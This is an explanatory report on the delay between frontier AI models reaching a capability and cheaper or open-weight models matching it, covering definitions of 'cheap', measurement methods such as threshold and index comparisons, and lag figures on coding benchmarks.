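# How long frontier AI capabilities take to reach cheap models: the record in coding, mathematics and image generation, and what it implies for cyber

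## What counts as a cheap model, and why the delay matters

The best-funded AI laboratories usually reach a new skill first. Other developers match it later, with models that cost less to use or that anyone can download. The lag is the time from when the first frontier model reaches a capability level to when the first cheap model does. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. Writers use "cheap" to mean at least three different things, and the measured lag can more than double depending on which one they mean.

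### Models, weights and training

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes on very large datasets. The developer pays for training once, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model is a separate, recurring cost, because every request takes time on specialized chips. Sellers usually bill by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anyone who obtains the weights pays to run the model but not to train it.

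The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Developers often call such releases "open", but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that they may still hold back the training data and other components. The weights are the part that matters for the lag, because they determine how the model behaves.

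Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, typically practice on examples of good answers followed by reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts earn a reward. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published figures for both stages in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It pretrained its base model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers then gave that model questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and logic, without worked solutions. They sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded those that reached the right answer in the right format. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

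That result matters for the lag because anyone with enough skill and hardware can continue post-training on public weights, so an open-weight model may become more capable after its release. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

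Researchers judge whether one model has matched another by comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Examples include the AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Codeforces, a programming contest site, rates competitors much as chess does. Models with equal scores may not be equally useful, and the same safety report describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results often overstate how well a system will do on real tasks.

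### Three meanings of "cheap"

Much of the research on the lag compares closed models with open-weight ones, and so counts a model as cheap if it is free to download. The hardware to run such a model may still be very expensive.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in the launch post Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, recommends running it on linked groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips of AI data centers. According to Kimi's model card, the model activates only 104 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, and stores its weights in a compact four-bit format. Memory remains the obstacle, because all the weights must be available whichever ones a given token uses. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of computing services, puts the weights at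 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than eight data-center chips with 192 gigabytes each can hold. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about fifty.

A low price per completed task is a different property. Most customers pay someone else to host the model, so the size of the download doesn't matter to them. Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's R1, also open-weight, cost $0.55 and $2.19 at its launch eighteen months earlier, when OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for its closed model o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. K3's output tokens were almost seven times as expensive as R1's. A closed model can also be cheap in this sense if its developer sets a low price.

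The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. An answer of 20,000 output tokens would have cost $1.20 from o1 and about four cents from R1, but R1 would lose part of that advantage if it needed three times as many tokens for the same task. R1's developers reported that the model sometimes produced far more reasoning than a simple question required.

A cheap model, in the strictest sense, is one that fits on a single consumer graphics card. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

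R1 met two of these standards for a cheap model but not the third. Anyone could download it and its price per token was low, but with 671 billion parameters it was far too large for a gaming card. At the same time, DeepSeek (2025) released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. The 32-billion-parameter version fits on one gaming card. It scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, compared with the 71.5% that DeepSeek reported for the full model.

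### Demonstration, sale and match

The lag can be measured from the date a laboratory publishes results demonstrating a capability or from the date customers can use the model. In both cases, it ends when a cheap model reaches the same level. The choice of starting date can change the measured lag a great deal.

The length of the delay depends on whether it is counted from a model's demonstration or its sale, as OpenAI's o1 shows. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented scores for o1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Customers that day got only an early version, o1-preview. The full model went on sale in December, on the 5th according to one Epoch AI dataset and the 17th according to another. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it described as performing on par with o1. o1's lead over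 open-weight models therefore lasted 4.3 months counted from the demonstration, but only 46 or 34 days counted from the sale of the full model.

The end of the lag can be ambiguous in the same way. Before releasing R1, DeepSeek put a preview called R1-lite-preview on its website, with a limit of 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the preview performed comparably to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. A follower had demonstrated the skill by then, but nobody outside the company could download the model. Moonshot also sold access to K3 before releasing the weights, but the gap was short. SemiAnalysis dates the model's release to 27 July 2026, the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights.

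The starting date matters most when a laboratory withholds a model. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a model's skill in January and starts selling the model in July, and an open-weight model matches that skill in September. The lag is eight months from the demonstration and two from the sale. If laboratories began to withhold models for longer, lags counted from the sale would shrink even if followers were no faster. The lag would be negative if a follower matched the skill before the sale. Withholding may also slow followers down, since they cannot distill from a model they cannot access.

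If the laboratory keeps the model secret, outsiders have no starting date. This matters in practice because some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies deploy only internally, as an article in Lawfare argues. To measure how fast followers catch up technically, the date of the demonstration is a better starting point than the sale date, and the date the model first existed would be better still. The sale date suits the narrower commercial question of how long paying customers had something that users of cheap models lacked.

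### A worked example: o1-preview and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI demonstrated o1-preview and put it on sale on the same day, so the starting date for measuring its lag is not in dispute. *How far behind are open models* uses it as an example. The paper measures lag as the time from when a closed model first crosses a score threshold on a benchmark to when an open-weight model crosses the same threshold. o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

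The developers' own scores show where R1 had caught up. They come from OpenAI for the o1 models and from *DeepSeek-R1* for R1.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1 (full version) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| MATH (for R1, a 500-problem subset) | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

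R1 was far ahead of o1-preview in competition mathematics and programming, and slightly behind it on science questions. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only with reinforcement learning, beat o1-preview on science, scoring 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, though its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Each company ran its own tests, so differences of a few points mean little. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an outside assessment, put R1 on par with o1 on benchmarks.

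Other tests gave a much longer lag. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and its questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on this test but did not reach the level of the closed ones. No open-weight model had reached that level eleven months after o1-preview appeared.

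The lag is also longer under a stricter definition of "cheap". In Epoch AI's data on models that fit on one consumer graphics card, the first to pass o1-preview's 73.3% on GPQA Diamond was LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025, ten months after o1-preview. The 4.3-month figure therefore holds for open-weight models with no limit on size, on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Applying it to other cases would require evidence.

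### Why people measure the lag

As long as only closed models have a skill, their developers can control who uses it and for what. They lose that control once a model with the same skill is released with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in their own paper that further training by others could compromise R1's safety protections.

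The three meanings of "cheap" also differ in who can control the model's use. A price cut on a closed model brings in more users but leaves the developer's controls in place. Open weights on the scale of K3 remove those controls, although most people who want to run such a model will have to rent machines from a company that could, in principle, refuse them. Running a model on a home computer involves no third party.

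The lag determines how long a company can profit from a technical lead. R1 went on sale less than seven weeks after the full o1, at about one twenty-seventh of o1's price per token.

The lag gives defenders and regulators time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defenses. Her argument depends on the difference between following the frontier and worrying about one fixed skill, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few largest and most expensive systems, but it has a harder task with a fixed skill because the cost of reproducing that skill falls quickly once someone has achieved it.

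The leading developers keep improving their models in the meantime. In the model presented in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), more efficient training eventually lets an actor with a moderate budget reach a given capability, but by then the largest investor has something substantially better. Defenders who can use the newest models may therefore keep an advantage. Toner expects this to work only in some cases, and treats it as one part of a broader effort.

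Estimates of the delay vary widely, partly because they measure different kinds of access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, and concludes that investment in resilience is the urgent priority. Its estimate counts paid access to closed models as public availability, although the developer's controls still apply to those models. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop, which its owner can use without anyone's permission.

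## How the delay is measured

Every estimate of the lag starts from a list of models with their release dates and scores. Researchers use two main methods to calculate the lag in months from this list. The threshold method measures how long open-weight models took to reach each score level on a single benchmark. The index method combines many benchmarks into one score per model, then compares the best closed and open-weight models. All the studies below define a cheap model as one with open weights, however much it costs to run. Their estimates range from about two months to about ten, and much of that variation comes from the choice of method.

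### The threshold method

An analyst using this method first picks a series of score levels on a benchmark, such as 5%, 10% and 15%. The lag at each level is the time from the day a closed model first passes it to the day an open-weight model does. Each level that both kinds of model have passed gives one measurement.

The o1-preview example in the previous section comes from a large study of this kind, published in 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong. The study applied the method to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and obtained about 110 measurements. The levels are five percentage points apart on most benchmarks, and closer together on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which several models had similar scores. For the tests of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, the levels are lengths of time, because METR estimates the length of the tasks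 a model can complete about half the time. If the same two models were compared at several levels of one benchmark, the study counted the pair once.

A single open-weight release can end several lags at once. Suppose closed models passed 30% in January, 40% in April and 50% in July, while the best open-weight model stood at 25%. If an open-weight model then scores 52% in September, it ends lags of eight, five and two months. All three enter the record, although a closed model had first passed 50% only two months earlier. For this reason the study includes a ten-month lag that ended with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although that model was less than ten months behind overall. The threshold method measures the time between a closed model first passing each level and an open-weight model doing so. That is usually longer than the time between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the closed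 model it most resembles.

### Public and private benchmarks

The LessWrong study found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so the choice of tests is unlikely to explain the shared trend.

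The authors suspect that developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, tune their models against public tests, or both. The authors expect a milder version of this problem on private tests, because developers train on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Large closed laboratories probably have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. The authors therefore guess that the lag on real work is longer still, but label this as speculation.

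Other biases, however, lengthen the measured lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score slightly, and this is hard to detect. The private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC puzzles have passed through the interfaces of closed models. If that exposure raised closed models' scores, those models reached the levels earlier than they otherwise would have. Both problems mainly affect private benchmarks, so they may explain part of the difference between the two sets.

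The winner's curse also biases the measurement. Scores depend partly on luck, so the first model to cross a level is more likely than average to have been lucky. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky score.

Gaps in the data are harder to assess. Few benchmarks cover every important model. The recorded lag is too long if the first open-weight model that would have reached a level was not tested, and too short if the missing model is a closed one. For each level, the authors had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether an untested model would probably have changed the result, and discarded the measurement if so. They overruled some of its decisions, but only to restore measurements it had rejected. They published the reasons, but a different judge would have kept a somewhat different set.

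The scores vary in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks have results from a single independent evaluator that tested all models under comparable settings. Developers supplied most of the scores on older tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so the trend is least reliable for 2023 and 2024. The study also can't separate the effect of a benchmark's subject matter on the lag from the effect of the benchmark being private. Its "reasoning" category has the longest lag, but all three benchmarks in it are private.

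Furniture assembly offers a useful check because developers had little reason to train for it. Epoch AI's staff once labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems at which step of the manual each part first appears. Epoch AI gave this as an example of how easy it still was to build a meaningful test with images. It later built a formal benchmark with 60 photos from three builds. Models have to spot assembly mistakes in a photo, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

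The seven-month delay falls between the study's public and private figures, which supports the view that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models. But this is only one test, and it is small. With 60 photos, chance alone can move a score near 80% by about five points, roughly as much as the frontier score rose each month. The test also depends on vision, in which developers of open-weight models may have invested less.

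### The index method

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that were tested on partly different sets of benchmarks. It statistically estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. The scale is anchored by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A chart of the best score to date has one stepped line for all models and a lower one for open-weight models. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given score is the lag in time, and the vertical distance on a given date is the gap in points. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged both measures using models released since January 2023. It found a lag of 3.5 months (about three in the headline), with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and a gap of 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap in points was zero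 for a time because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different procedure and found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

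That rule is generous because a model could lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as a match. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Open-weight models take four months to become hard to distinguish from a frontier model, but six months is the better estimate of how long they take to equal one.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers five months, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval. Both averages may understate the true lag, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and the index leaves out models that laboratories have not released.

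Other analysts have used the indexes of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open-weight model that outscored all earlier open-weight models with the first closed model to score at least as high, and counts the time between their dates as the lag. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 qualified. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The lag has shrunk since early 2025 by this measure, but the LessWrong study found that it had grown.

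The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. The index draws on benchmarks that are hard for today's models, including public ones such as GPQA Diamond, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy. SemiAnalysis divides the record into eras and uses the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each. The measured lag also depends heavily on single releases. DeepSeek V3, which set the longest lag on one measure, came out less than four weeks before R1, which set the shortest on the other.

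*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall figure, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to put models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

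Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by one day each day, as it does until a better open-weight model appears. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than the lag averaged over all days. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

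### Why points and months disagree

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap of early 2026 corresponds to nearly seven months rather than four. The strict matching rule gives six months, which removes most of the difference. The two measures can still differ because the frontier moves in jumps rather than at the steady rate of a trend line.

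The table below uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. The lag is the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model to score at least as high. The table converts points to time at 6 points a year in the first row and 14 in the others.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points | Gap converted at the trend rate | Actual lag |
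|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | 3.0 | 6.0 months | 13.8 months |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 7.6 | 6.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 10.7 | 9.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.7 months |

A model's lag in time and its gap in score can change by very different amounts. Frontier scores hardly rose in the year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so DeepSeek-V2 was almost 14 months behind but only 3 points lower. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, which widened the gap by more than 3 points but added only three days to the lag. Kimi K3 then halved the gap and barely changed the lag.

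Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September and observed that it resets with every release cycle. The next jump came soon afterwards, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The earlier trend would have put the frontier at about 168 by then, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

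Jumps also make the lag in time sensitive to small differences in score. Raschka measures R1's lag from the release of o1-preview and gets 130 days. On the ECI, R1 scored higher than o1-preview, so under the same rule the count starts at the release of the full o1 and comes to 34 days. For Kimi K3, the lag is 95 days on the Progress Index and 144 days on the ECI.

The ECI scores also show why threshold studies tend to report longer lags than release-day comparisons. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to pass the scores of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, 7.5 and 5.7 months after their respective releases. A threshold study would record both lags, while the release-day comparison in the table gives only 4.7 months.

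### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag on a given date is the time since a frontier model first reached the score of that day's best cheap model. The forward-looking lag is the time from that date until a cheap model reaches the score of that day's best frontier model. All the figures in the table are backward-looking lags, which an analyst can calculate immediately from past releases. Companies and governments often want to know the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until a cheap model catches up.

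The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal if the frontier and the followers both advance steadily at the same rate. They can differ widely when either advances suddenly. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the backward-looking lag on the ECI was 34 days. The best closed model that day was o1, which scored about 3 points higher than R1. No open-weight model reached o1's score until Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3-235B on 25 July, so the forward-looking lag was 186 days. Anyone who had used the 34-day lag as a forecast would have expected open-weight models to reach o1's level by late February.

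The two lags also differ when one side improves faster. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can handle. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones, and closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla's estimate of the lag is 4.4 months, the time closed models take to improve by that factor. Open-weight models, which improve faster, would need only about 3.1 months. That forward-looking figure holds only if they keep improving at the same rate, and the LessWrong study's finding that the lag has been growing is a reason to doubt it.

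### Lags that have not ended

At any moment, some frontier scores have no open-weight match. GPT-5.4 Pro's ECI score, from 5 March 2026, was still unmatched on 1 September, after 180 days. Statisticians call such a lag censored, meaning that only its minimum length is known. Leaving these cases out biases the average lag downward, because long lags are the most likely to be unfinished.

Suppose an analyst has five lags. Three ended after 4, 5 and 7 months, and two are still open after 8 and 10 months. The median of the finished lags is 5 months, but the median of all five must be higher, because three of them lasted longer than 5 months.

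The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes the open cases. It tracks the share of lags still running:

- At 4 months, one of five lags ends, which leaves a share of 4/5, or 0.8.
- At 5 months, one of the remaining four ends, and the share falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6.
- At 7 months, one of the remaining three ends, and the share falls to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

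The median lag is the time at which the share of lags still open first drops to half or less, which is 7 months here. An open lag counts for as long as analysts have observed it and then leaves the calculation. If a sixth lag had started only 3 months ago, it would leave before the first one ended, and the median would still be 7 months.

The estimator assumes that lags that have not yet ended will end at about the same rate as the others did at the same age. That may be wrong if the newest frontier skills are harder to copy, or if laboratories have begun to withhold the models that followers learn from. The lags are also not independent, since one strong open-weight release can end several on the same day. With only a handful of lags, the correction is rough.

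The LessWrong study deals with the problem differently and assigns each lag to the date it ended. Every period then includes only finished lags, so the present can be compared with the past. Sorting them by starting date would create a false trend. A lag that began six months ago and has already ended must have lasted less than six months, so the newest closed models would always seem to have had the shortest leads.

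## Coding

Coding benchmarks measure the share of programming problems a model solves, checking each answer by running tests on it. The problems have grown from single functions to projects that would take an engineer days, so no one benchmark covers the whole period. On widely used public benchmarks, open-weight models have recently taken two to three months to match a closed model's score. On METR's longer, private tasks, the lag was about eight months in late 2025, when METR last published a result for an open-weight model.

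### Lags by benchmark

The table applies the threshold method to coding, with each model's own score in parentheses. METR measures task lengths by how long a human expert needs, and calls them time horizons.

| Benchmark | Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% | Codex, July 2021 | CodeGen 16B (29.3%), March 2022 | 8.6 |
| HumanEval | 67% | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Phind's Code Llama 34B (67.6%), 25 August 2023 | 5.4 |
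| SWE-bench Verified | 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version, 22 October 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (49.2%), 20 January 2025 | 3.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%), 24 November 2025 | MiniMax M2.5 (80.2%), February 2026 | 3.2 at most |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35% | Claude Sonnet 4 (42.7%), 22 May 2025 | GLM-4.5 (35.5%), 28 July 2025 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 60% | Claude Mythos Preview (77.8%), 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.2 (62.1%), 13 June 2026 | 2.2 |
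| METR time horizon | 5 minutes | GPT-4 (5.4), 14 March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B (5.2), 19 September 2024 | 18.2 |
| METR time horizon | 15 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18.2), 20 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (18.5), 26 December 2024 | 6.2 |
| METR time horizon | 25 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version (29.0), 22 October 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (26.9), 20 January 2025 | 3.0 |
| METR time horizon | 30 minutes | o1 (39.2), 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528 (31.2), 28 May 2025 | 5.7 |
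| METR time horizon | 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54.2), 24 February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (58), November 2025 | 8.4 |

OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021 along with Codex, an early model for writing code. It has 164 short Python problems, each of which requires writing a single function. Salesforce's open-weight CodeGen matched Codex's score the following spring. The search company Phind matched GPT-4's original score a little over five months after OpenAI reported it, by training Meta's newly released Code Llama on about 80,000 programming problems. GPT-4 had improved by then. Another group of developers tested the version available to customers in August 2023 and got 82%, which was higher than the score Phind had matched.

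Even then, a narrow coding test could show a much shorter lag than a broader set of tests. SemiAnalysis combined HumanEval with three tests of knowledge and school mathematics. By that measure, open-weight models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, almost a year after Phind's release.

### SWE-bench Verified and the 440-day claim

SWE-bench Verified replaced HumanEval as the standard test in 2024. Its 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must edit the project's code so that the tests pass. Epoch AI found that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

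The Citizen Hacker site tracks how close open-weight models are to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted to a few partner organizations. The site's *When does the capability Anthropic refused to release become available to everyone?* puts the open-weight lag on this benchmark at about 440 days for a score of 49%, falling to about 106 days for 80%.

The later figure is close to the lag implied by the developers' scores. BD Brain Drip, a secondary source, reports that MiniMax M2.5 had scored 80.2% by February 2026, at most 96 days after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The earlier figure, 440 days, looks far too long. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 only 90 days after Anthropic reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 440-day lag would have lasted until January 2026, and several open-weight models had scored above 60% by then.

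One could reasonably object to using R1 here, because DeepSeek ran it inside a fixed procedure that found the faulty code, generated patches and chose among them, whereas Claude worked as an agent and decided its own next steps. If only agents count, the lag was almost nine months, ending in about July 2025, when Moonshot reported 65.8% for Kimi K2. By this stricter standard the lag still shrank, from almost nine months to about three, but Citizen Hacker's figures overstate the fall.

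### METR's time horizons and the Doubleword finding

METR's tests matter here because METR runs every model itself on private tasks. In June 2025, it tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. The lags in the table, calculated from METR's published data, fell from 18 months to three months by January 2025 and then grew.

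The last row depends on a comment under *How far behind are open models*, which gives Kimi K2 a horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lag in the first row may be too long, since METR's data do not include Llama 3.1 405B, which came out two months before Qwen2.5. Differences between individual models are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3's horizon was about 15 seconds longer than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its confidence interval runs from 9 to 35 minutes. METR spent only about one working day per model getting the best performance out of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than on some earlier models, and this may have made their lags look longer.

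The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026 but lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's data therefore can't show whether the strong open-weight releases of 2026 shortened the lag, which had been growing.

The second trend claim points in the opposite direction. In an analysis for the computing company Doubleword, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) examined 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. On the coding index, the backward-looking lag fell from 15 months to one or two. The average over all 18 measures stayed flat at just under five months, because the lag grew moderately on most of the others.

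METR's data support the starting point. In September 2024, Qwen2.5-72B, the best open-weight model METR had tested by then, was still slightly below GPT-4, which was 18 months older. Much of the fall in the lag then came from DeepSeek's releases over the next four months. The end point of one or two months is harder to reconcile with METR's figure of eight months, although the two figures come from different dates. The shorter figure is close to the lags on SWE-bench Pro, so it probably describes short, public coding tasks fairly well.

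### The 2026 models

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview passed 60% in April 2026, when the best model without access restrictions scored about 59%, according to Citizen Hacker. Sixty-seven days later, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 reached 62.1%. The lag was a little shorter measured from Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3% and which Anthropic put on general sale later in April. GLM-5.2 also beat GPT-5.5, which had been released 51 days earlier and scored 58.6%.

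The lag on this benchmark was about the same a year earlier. On Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 was the earliest model to score above 35%, and GLM-4.5, released 67 days later, was also above 35%. GLM-4.5 scored within a percentage point of GPT-5, which OpenAI released ten days after it. The leaderboard covers few models, so an untested closed model may have passed 35% before Claude Sonnet 4.

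Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete technical jobs by typing commands into a computer. The test has changed so often that scores from different versions can't be combined into one series. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on version 2.1, four points below Claude Opus 4.8, but only 4.6% on version 3.0. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 28.3% on version 3.0 two months later, according to KrASIA. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 66% on version 4.0. Calculating a lag would require dated scores for closed models on the same version.

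FrontierSWE consists of much larger projects. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on the benchmark's first version, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8. In August, GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, which had launched 66 days earlier. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but planned to withhold its weights for about two weeks during security checks, which adds that much to any lag for people who wanted to download it.

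Moonshot's Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in coding than in general ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) judged its coding comparable to current American frontier models, the oldest of which had launched 49 days earlier. On GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, K3 was at the frontier alongside Fable 5. On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, it was almost five months behind.

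### Ties on short tasks, gaps on long ones

GLM-5.2 is a good test of whether these short lags hold for harder work. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 software jobs that each take several hours, it solved 13%, compared with 26% for Opus 4.8, 16% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for GPT-5.5. The average attempt used 27 million tokens. Floyd, in *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon*, argues that small differences in reliability multiply over a long job.

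If any mistake ruins the job and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A model that gets 96% of steps right finishes 82% of five-step jobs, and one that gets 93% right finishes 70%. For forty-step jobs, the figures are 20% and 5.5%. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but one mistake can also cause others.

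GLM-5.2 scored half as high as Opus 4.8 but came out only 16 days after it. Opus 4.7, the earlier closed model that had already passed GLM-5.2's score, was about two months old, which is roughly the lag on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2's predecessor had solved just 1% of the tasks. With only 20 tasks in the test, the 13 points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 amount to fewer than three tasks, which is weak evidence for a lasting gap. Still, on long tasks like these, a user needs about eight attempts per success at a 13% success rate, against four at 26%, so GLM-5.2 saves money only if each attempt costs less than half as much.

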